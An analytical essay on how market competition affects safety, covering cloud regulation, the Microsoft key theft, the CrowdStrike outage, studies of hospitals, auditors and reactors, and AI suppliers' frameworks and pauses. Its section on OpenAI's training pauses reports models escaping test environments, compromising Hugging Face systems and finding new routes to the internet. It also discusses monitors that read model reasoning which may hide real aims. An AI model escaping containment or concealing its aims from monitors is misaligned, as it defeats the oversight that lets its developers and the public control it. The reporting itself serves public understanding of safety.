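The CMA relied on persuasion to make switching easier, and its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what AWS and Microsoft offered in March. UK customers who switch, even if they move only one service, can move their data out free for 180 days, up from 90 at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. Customers who use several clouds pay no more than cost to send data between them. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* notes that the commitments are not binding, although both companies promised to write the new terms into customers' contracts.

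*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped the fees for leaving and linked their data centers directly to those of competitors, starting with Google. The CMA still wanted it to be easier to manage logins across clouds and to move whole systems between them. In November it began collecting evidence from cloud developers on both problems.

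These concessions probably cost the companies little, since they partly extend to Britain what the EU's Data Act already required. Free data removal also doesn't reduce the work of rewriting software for a new provider. The CMA wrote in March that the effect on customers' choice remained to be seen. It expects AI coding agents to make switching at least somewhat easier.

The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing and opened an investigation of the company's business software in May. In October it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status, which would allow it to impose rules of conduct. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027. Microsoft disagrees and describes all its products as open, including its AI assistant, Copilot. The CMA wants to examine early, among other matters, whether customers can freely choose other AI tools, so the case now directly concerns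 the market for models.

### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the work of a panel of US officials and private experts, sets out how this became possible:

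1. Microsoft created a digital key in 2016 for signing the tokens that let people into their accounts. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put this off.
2. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand. In 2021 that process led to a large outage, and the company stopped replacing them altogether. It had not yet automated the work for consumer accounts, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old.
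3. A separate flaw allowed a key meant for consumer accounts to open business accounts as well.
4. The hackers obtained the key. Microsoft didn't notice, and by the time of the review it still did not know how they had done it.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Its strongest evidence came from comparing Microsoft with other cloud companies. Google replaced keys automatically where it could and kept a record of the tokens it issued so that it could recognize forged ones. AWS signed each request so that the signature authorized only that action. Each safeguard the Board recommended was already in use at one or more major cloud companies, so it is unlikely that all of them were impractical for Microsoft.

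The Board also criticized what Microsoft told its customers. In September 2023, the company published a probable explanation of the theft, but soon realized it had no evidence for an essential part. It corrected the statement six months later, after repeated questions from the Board. Until then, customers deciding how far to trust Microsoft's cloud had inaccurate information.

### Security as an optional extra

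The State Department discovered the intrusion because its more expensive licence included a log of who had opened which mailbox, and its staff had written an alarm to search the log for odd patterns. Customers on cheaper plans could not see the log. Mussa and Rosen's theory predicts this sort of tiering by quality and price.

The log was worth far more to customers as a group than to the State Department alone, because the department's warning led Microsoft to 21 other organizations. Customers have no reason to count benefits to others when they choose a plan. Suppose a log costs each customer $50,000 a year, 20 customers would each pay up to $30,000 for it, and a warning from any one of them would protect all 20. None of them would buy the log, although a single copy would be worth $600,000 a year to the group.

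The Board called for cloud companies to stop selling detailed security logs as an extra, a practice Microsoft had followed "until recently". It said customers should get records of all access to their business data at no further charge, and cloud companies should keep those records for at least six months. Deployers of models need similar records to find out whether an agent has exceeded its instructions or whether someone has stolen their access to a supplier's API. If a supplier sells those records only with its top plan, deployers on lower plans will lack them, as cloud customers did.

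### Did locked-in customers make Microsoft careless?

The Board blamed Microsoft's corporate culture and did not analyze its market power, but the CMA's findings make it plausible that market power contributed. Customers were unable or unwilling to switch away from several of Microsoft's products, and the company's share of cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area grew between 2020 and 2024, when the failures occurred. If some customers did leave over security, others more than replaced them.

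AWS is a problem for this explanation. Its share of cloud infrastructure was about as large as Microsoft's, and its customers faced similar barriers to leaving, yet it had the safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft's consumer login system was more than 20 years old, and old software is expensive to rebuild. A similar group of hackers breached Google in 2009, and Google redesigned its systems afterward. Either the age of a company's software or its experience of an attack could matter more than lock-in.

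Competition may even have contributed to the failure. The Board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider holding back new features until security improved, so that the two would not compete for resources. A company under pressure to match its rivals' features can neglect security even if its customers are loyal. Microsoft's response to the 2021 outage also suggests a problem separate from lock-in and rivalry. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but they cannot see that a key is five years old. When Microsoft stopped replacing keys, it protected reliability at the expense of security.

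Lock-in therefore helps explain why Microsoft lost so little business after the intrusion, but it is much less certain that lock-in caused the intrusion. Establishing whether it did would require comparing many companies whose customers differ in how easily they can switch suppliers.

*Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), the company president's written testimony to Congress, accepts responsibility for every issue the Board raised and promises to act on all 16 recommendations that applied to Microsoft. The company had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security. It had added 1,600 security engineers that year, planned to add another 800, and would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security. These figures measure effort rather than results, but Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, also saw significant work to repair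 the foundations of Microsoft's security, as described in *Cyber Safety Review Board*.

Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it twice, after a Russian attack in January 2024 and after the Cyber Safety Review Board's review. It acted under pressure from hackers, federal investigators and Congress, and the federal government is also one of its largest customers. When a supplier's customers seldom leave, a public investigation may give it a stronger incentive to improve security than the market does. The Department of Homeland Security weakened that incentive in January 2025 by dismissing the Board's members.

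### One fault, many victims

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that less than 1 percent of all Windows computers failed, but the damage was widespread because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals.

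CrowdStrike had several large competitors, including Microsoft, so a fault can spread this far without a monopoly. Careful customers could do little to protect themselves. Many had chosen to stay one version behind on the main software to avoid untested changes, but this setting did not apply to the type of file that failed. A deployer that stays on a fixed version of a model has the same problem if the supplier can still change the filters around the model.

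The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion in the CrowdStrike outage and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of it. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and put its own loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions, less than 2 percent of the loss Delta claimed. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case go ahead.

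CrowdStrike's share price fell by more than a third in about two weeks, and the company offered customers free products to keep them. But it retained about 97 percent of its subscription revenue, and its share price had recovered by November. After the accident, it began to release such updates in stages and let customers control when they arrive, which it could have done earlier.

The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 began when a fault in the software that manages internet addresses for one of its databases in northern Virginia deleted the database's address, so other programs could no longer find it. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and several British banks had trouble, and AWS took about 15 hours to restore everything. AWS's standard remedy is a credit against future bills. If the credit is a tenth of the monthly bill, a shop that pays AWS $10,000 a month and loses $200,000 in sales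 might get $1,000.

The CMA expects customers who can easily use several clouds to be better protected from such failures. Being able to switch between model suppliers should likewise protect customers from outages, but less so from mistakes that different suppliers' models share. In both outages, contracts left most of the loss with customers, so the supplier had much less reason to prevent it than if it had borne all the damage. In Tsoy's model, higher fees reward safety, but customers who cannot judge the risk beforehand will not pay them.

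### Where rivalry improved safety

Economists have measured the effect of competition on safety more carefully in other industries. England's hospitals are an especially useful case because governments introduced competition there twice and got opposite results.

In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts with local health authorities and family doctors. The purchasers negotiated prices and could see how long patients waited, but nobody published death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, compared hospitals that had many rivals nearby with hospitals that had few, before and after this competition began. They found that competition shortened waiting times but raised deaths after heart attacks, because hospitals improved what purchasers could see and let other aspects of care decline.

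From 2006 the government let patients choose their hospital, published more information on quality and set the prices itself. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) again compared places with more and less scope for competition, and this time found that competition saved lives. Where the HHI was 10 percent lower, the death rate after heart attacks was roughly 3 percent lower, and hospitals did not spend more.

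People with heart attacks do not shop around for a hospital, but they benefited because hospitals that wanted to attract other patients became better in general. Safety training done to win hospitals as customers could similarly protect hobbyists who use the same model. In 2006 the government changed both the information available to patients and the way prices were set, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed to the improvement. When prices are fixed, a hospital can win patients only through quality. Model suppliers set their own prices and could respond to competition by spending less on safety, as hospitals did with quality in the 1990s.

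Software companies also respond to rivals. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examines flaws shared by several companies' products. A company repaired such a flaw faster when more of its competitors shared it, and also when it affected companies in other markets, which could not take its customers. The pressure therefore comes partly from the risk of attack, since one company's repair can show attackers where to look in the other companies' products.

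A related study, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues' *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), found that public disclosure of a flaw raised the chance that the vendor would release a patch on any given day to nearly two and a half times its previous level. Few changes in market structure are likely to have so large an effect. However, releasing updates quickly also carries risks, as the CrowdStrike update shows.

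### Where rivalry rewarded leniency

New York requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested, usually at a private garage. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while everyone breathes the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed. In California, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found that drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

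Companies that issue bonds are in a similar position to these drivers. They pay for their own credit ratings and want good ones, and investors lose money if a rating is too generous. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined the growth of Fitch as a third large agency beside Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). Where Fitch had gained a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

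Fitch did not gain market share at random, which weakens the result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) attributes the pattern to differences between industries that affected both Fitch's share and the ratings. The evidence from emissions tests is stronger because it covers far more sellers and includes what individual customers did after a failed test.

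*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that shows how to remove auditors' incentive to please the companies they audit. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, but random assignment makes it the best evidence here that such a reform works.

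### Who sees the harm and who suffers it

Most of these results depend on whether the buyer can see the harm and whether the buyer suffers it.

| Case | Could the buyer see the harm? | Did the buyer suffer it? | What competition did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Yes | Fewer deaths |
| Hospitals in the 1990s | Waits, but not death rates | Patients did | Shorter waits, more deaths |
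| Software flaws | Once public | Yes | Faster repairs |
| Emissions tests | Hardly | Hardly | More lenient tests |
| Ratings of company bonds | Yes | No, investors did | More generous ratings (disputed) |
| Ratings of insurers | Yes | No, policyholders did | Stricter ratings |
| Nuclear plants | No | Rarely | Fewer safety problems |

The rule works well for the first four cases but fails for insurers. A.M. Best had long been the only agency rating most insurers when S&P entered the market. *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) found that S&P set a higher standard than A.M. Best for a similar rating. The sounder insurers in each of A.M. Best's categories paid for a second rating because it set them apart from weaker ones. Buyers may therefore prefer a strict evaluator, even where others bear the harm, if its approval helps them win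 customers. A careful AI supplier could want a demanding auditor for the same reason.

Nuclear power is another exception. Beginning in the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of the commercial US reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Households cannot tell which reactor is safest, and most would be far from an accident. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, using records of events such as unplanned shutdowns and fires, and found that safety improved after the sales.

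The owner's losses from outages probably explain this. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sits idle for a day loses the sale of 24,000 megawatt-hours, worth $1.2 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. Under the old rules, a utility could often pass such losses on to its customers. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the change raised the reactors' operating performance by 10 percent, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. Much of the work that prevents outages also prevents accidents. Federal inspectors monitored the reactors throughout, and a few companies bought many of them, so competition increased alongside concentration and under a strong regulator.

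Airlines show that quality can suffer even when buyers are themselves in danger. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that US airlines with lower profits went on to have more accidents, especially the smaller airlines. Crashes are too rare for passengers to compare airlines by their crash records. An airline short of money can cut maintenance spending for years before anyone notices, and price competition that destroys margins makes this more tempting.

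### How far the comparisons carry over to models

The hospital and software cases are the closest comparison for ordinary errors that a deployer's customers notice. Competition should reduce these errors if buyers have good information. But the leading models change within months, so a safety record can be out of date by the time it is reliable.

Rare failures also take many observations to measure. Suppose one model gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 uses and another does so twice as often. A buyer would need records of about 1.2 million uses of each model to have a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A large supplier may handle that many requests in an hour, while a clinic will not see as many in years, and in either case someone has to identify the dangerous advice. Suppliers could therefore compare models this way, but buyers could not unless suppliers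 published what they knew or let an outsider count the failures.

Safeguards against misuse resemble the emissions test, since both inconvenience the customer to protect other people. Model suppliers probably face less pressure to be lenient than emissions testers do, because nearly every driver wants to pass, while few business customers want to commit fraud and those who do bring in little revenue. But a strict filter also blocks some harmless requests, which may drive honest customers away. A supplier that loosens its filter to keep those customers also lets some fraud through.

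Outside evaluators of models have the same conflict of interest as rating agencies if the supplier chooses and pays them. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would help more than having more of them compete. Such a system is harder to arrange for models than for factory chimneys, because a second inspector can repeat a chimney measurement, while nobody yet knows how to measure a model's dangerous abilities.

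Nuclear power is the closest comparison for catastrophic risk, but the evidence from it is limited. Hausman could count shutdowns and fires but not meltdowns, because none of the reactors had one. The improvement depended on a close link between large accidents and the small faults that immediately cost owners money. An AI model that becomes more reliable in daily use may still be just as able to help design a pathogen, and a model with hidden aims would not cause an outage that alerted its owner. Reactor owners also had decades of experience with designs that changed slowly.

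After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident at any plant could have closed them all. They could allow these inspections because they mostly served separate territories. Foundation model suppliers share a similar risk, but they compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would learn how to build a better product.

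## How suppliers have used access and changed safety commitments

Foundation model suppliers can already examine each other's products by buying access like any other customer. In 2025 Anthropic twice withdrew access from a customer for competitive reasons. In 2026 the leading suppliers limited who could use their strongest models and rewrote their safety promises, and OpenAI paused training.

### Two customers that competed with Anthropic

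Windsurf makes a coding tool that runs on models from several suppliers. In June 2025 it reported that Anthropic had sharply reduced its direct access to two Claude models, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic also did not give it direct access to the newer Claude 4 models, so Windsurf's users had to use their own Anthropic accounts.

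The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. The main one was press reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, since Kaplan thought it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The other was a shortage of computing power.

A shortage explains why Anthropic had to ration access but not why it cut Windsurf's. The American Bazaar noted that other coding tools, including Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 at launch. A wish to protect Claude Code, the coding product Anthropic had launched that February, would not easily explain the choice either, because Cursor also competed with Claude Code. In July, OpenAI's planned takeover of Windsurf fell through, Cognition, the maker of Devin,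 bought the company, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access. Windsurf was still a competitor, so the change of buyer is a better explanation than competition. Anthropic's records of how it divided its capacity that summer could settle the question.

The Windsurf case matters for safety because a deployer that has to replace its main model in a hurry has little time to test the new one. Nobody at Anthropic claimed that Windsurf was unsafe.

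On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic called this use a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that its use was "industry standard" and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. According to The American Bazaar, Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

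That exception matters more for safety than the ban does. Later in August the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models, so a supplier can deny access to a competitor's product team while still granting it to the safety team. But the company being tested grants this access voluntarily and could withdraw it after an embarrassing result.

Anthropic may instead have wanted to inconvenience OpenAI, though losing a coding tool days before GPT-5 came out could hardly have changed the model. It would help to know when Anthropic first learned of OpenAI's use of the tool, and whether it has enforced the same term against engineers at Google or xAI.

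In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its services if they are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China. It cited national security and the danger that these companies would use Claude to build competing models. The rule covers a Chinese-owned travel agency as well as a Chinese AI company, so it is much broader than Anthropic would need to hold back competitors.

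### Selling the strongest models to a few

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale. It gave access through Project Glasswing to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to about 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic said it limited access because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts, so defenders needed a head start.

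In June, Anthropic released a safer version more widely. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, its next model. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did reach that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

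OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a tiered release of the Astra model. Ordinary customers would get the model with stronger safeguards. Its advanced security abilities would go first to a small group of testers, then to defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, so it accepted some disruption to paying customers for the sake of people who were not customers.

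Selective release also has commercial explanations. A large model is expensive to run, and a supplier short of chips may prefer to serve a few rich customers. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell is good advertising. A supplier could also favor its allies when choosing who gets access.

The details fit these explanations only partly. Google and Microsoft sell models or products that compete with Anthropic's, yet both were launch partners. A shortage of chips would not explain why OpenAI restricted one kind of use and sold the model for others, because answering a security question takes about as much computing as answering any other question of the same length. The advertising explanation is harder to rule out, since a supplier would publish alarming test results whether it was sincerely worried about a model or wanted attention. A supplier restricting access for publicity would have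 little reason to continue once a competitor offered the same ability without restrictions, so how each company responds in that situation would help show its motive.

Market structure determines how much such a restriction can achieve. If a second supplier sells an equally capable model to anybody four months later, defenders gain four months. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access, and few other suppliers could match them in 2026, so the restriction probably did delay attackers. Concentration at the frontier helped because both leaders wanted the delay. The drawback is that software makers outside the two programs have to wait for a participant to find their flaws.

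### What the contracts leave with the deployer

Suppliers' standard contracts also restrict what thousands of less prominent customers can build. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's standard business terms, as of 2025, had a narrower restriction, against using the model's output to develop competing AI models. OpenAI's wording allows a deployer to build a coding assistant that competes with OpenAI's own, but the same assistant built on Claude might breach Anthropic's terms.

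Cursor still has access, so Anthropic plainly does not enforce its wording literally. But a deployer cannot tell in advance when its product will become too competitive, and this uncertainty gives the supplier some power over the deployer even if the supplier never acts.

The two companies had similar usage policies in 2025. Both banned fraud and weapons development and reserved the right to suspend customers. Both also expected a qualified person to be involved when a product gives advice in fields such as law and medicine. To meet the supplier's requirement, the deployer has to find a doctor or lawyer and pay for their time.

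The contracts protect deployers best against copyright claims. Both suppliers promised to defend business customers against lawsuits over the model's training data or output, with exceptions such as output the customer had altered. For most other losses, both limited their liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

Suppose the maker of an app that summarizes doctor's visits pays its model supplier $60,000 a year, under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. An update makes the model leave out drug doses, and patients win $2 million from the app's maker. Even if the model were entirely at fault, the app's maker could recover only about $60,000 from the supplier, or 3 percent of its loss. The patients never signed the contract, so it does not stop them from suing the supplier directly, but they would have to trace the fault through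 at least two companies.

So the supplier keeps a well-understood legal risk, which it can spread over all its customers, and passes on the risk of wrong answers, the one that safety training reduces. Deployers could still reward that training by paying higher fees, as in Tsoy's model, but only where they can judge the risk and pay for the damage.

Having two suppliers with nearly the same liability cap does not help a deployer that wants better protection. Suppliers may offer similar terms because the losses are too uncertain to insure, or because few buyers ask for better ones. The contracts that hospitals and banks negotiate privately would show which explanation is right. If the biggest buyers get much higher caps, suppliers can bear the risk, and small deployers lack the bargaining power to get the same terms.

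### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework sets out what a supplier will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, hoping to start a "race to the top" in which competitors would copy and improve on each other's safeguards. Anthropic (2026) considers this part of the plan a success, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies also adopted filters similar to Anthropic's against biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

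Governments were also asking for safety frameworks, however. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised governments that they would have one. Imitation and official pressure probably both contributed to their spread. Companies that copied Anthropic without being asked to by a government would be the best evidence for the race to the top. Frameworks have since become partly compulsory, and OpenAI now has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its duties under Californian and European law.

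A framework can also tie a supplier's standards to those of a careless competitor. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause for the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, "we may adjust our requirements", it wrote in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It set itself four conditions:

1. It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed.
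2. It would announce the adjustment publicly.
3. It would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause. Its conditions soften it but do not remove the problem. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a new competitor at 40. A requirement to stay above that competitor would still let OpenAI drop to 45. If every careful supplier had such a clause, the least careful supplier would set the floor for all of them, much as in Polborn's model. The third condition is the main protection, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

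OpenAI may have included the clause for reasons other than wanting to relax its safeguards. A supplier might reason that a safeguard against misuse achieves nothing once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. That argument works for misuse but not for a model that acts against its owner's wishes, because an accident at one supplier does not make an accident at another less likely. If OpenAI ever invokes the clause, the kind of safeguard it relaxes will show whether it followed this reasoning.

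### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first framework, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that made no such unconditional promise.

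Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Alongside its own plans, Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. To the press, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

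What remains of the pledge depends largely on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
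| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row covers the situation that race models describe, where a promise to pause would set a developer back most. After readers objected, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. The July 2026 version adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the table does not cover. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this statement of intent.

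Polborn's model supports Anthropic's stated reason, because in that model a stricter supplier falls behind without making anyone safer. Gan's model does not fully support it, because a supplier that slows down alone still lowers the risk, though far less than a common rule would. But Gan's model leaves out the careful supplier's loss of influence, which is part of Anthropic's argument. Whether a pause by Anthropic would help therefore depends on how much safety research the company would lose and whether others would use that research. Anthropic has published no estimate of either.

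Anthropic also had reasons other than competition for changing its promise. It could not tell whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but after a long laboratory trial it still could not argue that the risk was high. It also pointed out that the RAND Corporation, a research organization, considers the highest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible". A monopolist would have had both problems, but it could have waited for better tests without losing customers. Competition therefore still helps to explain why Anthropic changed the promise instead of keeping it and stopping.

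The cynical explanation is that Anthropic wanted to be free to sell whatever it built and used competitors as an excuse. The first row of the table provides a way to test this. If Anthropic gains a clear lead and still does not delay when its safety case is weak, competition was not the real obstacle.

Rules can also loosen in steps too small to notice. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how organizations come to treat departures from safety norms as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet, and stresses that this requires no bad faith. One of its cases is Boeing, which responded to a new Airbus model by modifying the old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, and then made a series of compromises that each seemed acceptable.

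Some of Anthropic's earlier changes fit this description better than its February 2026 rewrite, which the company announced and defended. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of testing three days late and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand.

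Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that the longer interval was meant to avoid rushed tests. In the policy's changelog, it justifies the second change by saying that insiders were not an important part of the threats the safeguards addressed. Both reasons may be right. To tell sensible revision from a gradual weakening of commitments, one would need to know whether the company also tightened rules when no deadline was near. It did tighten some rules. In April 2026, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to approve outside reviewers.

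### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI's decision to pause some training in 2026 suggests that rivalry does not always push safety down. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

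OpenAI's reason, given in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was that its monitoring and security had to stay ahead of what the models could do. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff who receive an alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and otherwise should pause the activity. Part of this monitoring reads the model's written reasoning. This is the main reservation in Fortune (2026), because research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that such reasoning does not always reveal a model's real aims.

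Despite these improvements, an OpenAI research model got limited access to the internet in September, and the company paused training again (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, this pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Afterward, it moved this training to offline environments and used its strongest models to look for ways out. The models found some, including new paths to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

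Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, did not pause. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

OpenAI had several reasons to pause besides concern for the public. Its models had just attacked another company, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and the loss of its own secrets. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. These motives suggest that a supplier is more likely to pause after an accident that has hurt it than because of a danger that would mostly hurt others.

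The pauses were also short. Based on the value of a head start in Gan's model, stopping completely for all 25 days of the two pauses would worsen OpenAI's odds against a rival by about 6 percent. OpenAI did not stop completely in August, and some of the engineering would have been necessary anyway. OpenAI has since said the decision hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Its internal schedules and records of how it used the idled chips during the pauses would show how large the setback was.

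In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because each can see what the other does. Competitors heard of OpenAI's first pause, which lasted two weeks, only after it had ended. They had no chance to match it, which limits what the pause can show about how rivals respond. The September pause became public within a week, which made it a better signal, though still a brief one. OpenAI now wants all developers to meet agreed safety conditions before they pass each new level of capability. It argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind. Anthropic gave nearly the same reason in February for dropping its pledge.

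### The Pentagon looks for another supplier

Suppliers also set limits on what customers may do, and a large enough customer can challenge those limits. In early 2026 Claude was already in use on the US military's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 24 February, the day Anthropic published its new safety framework, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of that week to agree.

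Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance on this scale was incompatible with democratic values. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace them. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its sales to defense contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

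Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two concerns and had addressed them in other ways. The contract referred to existing law and policy, the models would run only in the cloud with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and cleared OpenAI staff would be involved. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had rushed the deal.

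A second supplier can weaken the first supplier's power to insist on limits on use. Suppose a buyer values the best model at 100 without limits and at 90 with them, and that all models cost the same. The buyer accepts the limits if no other model will do, or if a second supplier offers a model worth 80 without limits. If the second model is worth 95 without limits, the buyer switches, and the first supplier's limits protect nobody. But if the second supplier insists on the same limits, which lower the value of its model to 85, the buyer stays with the first supplier and accepts its limits.

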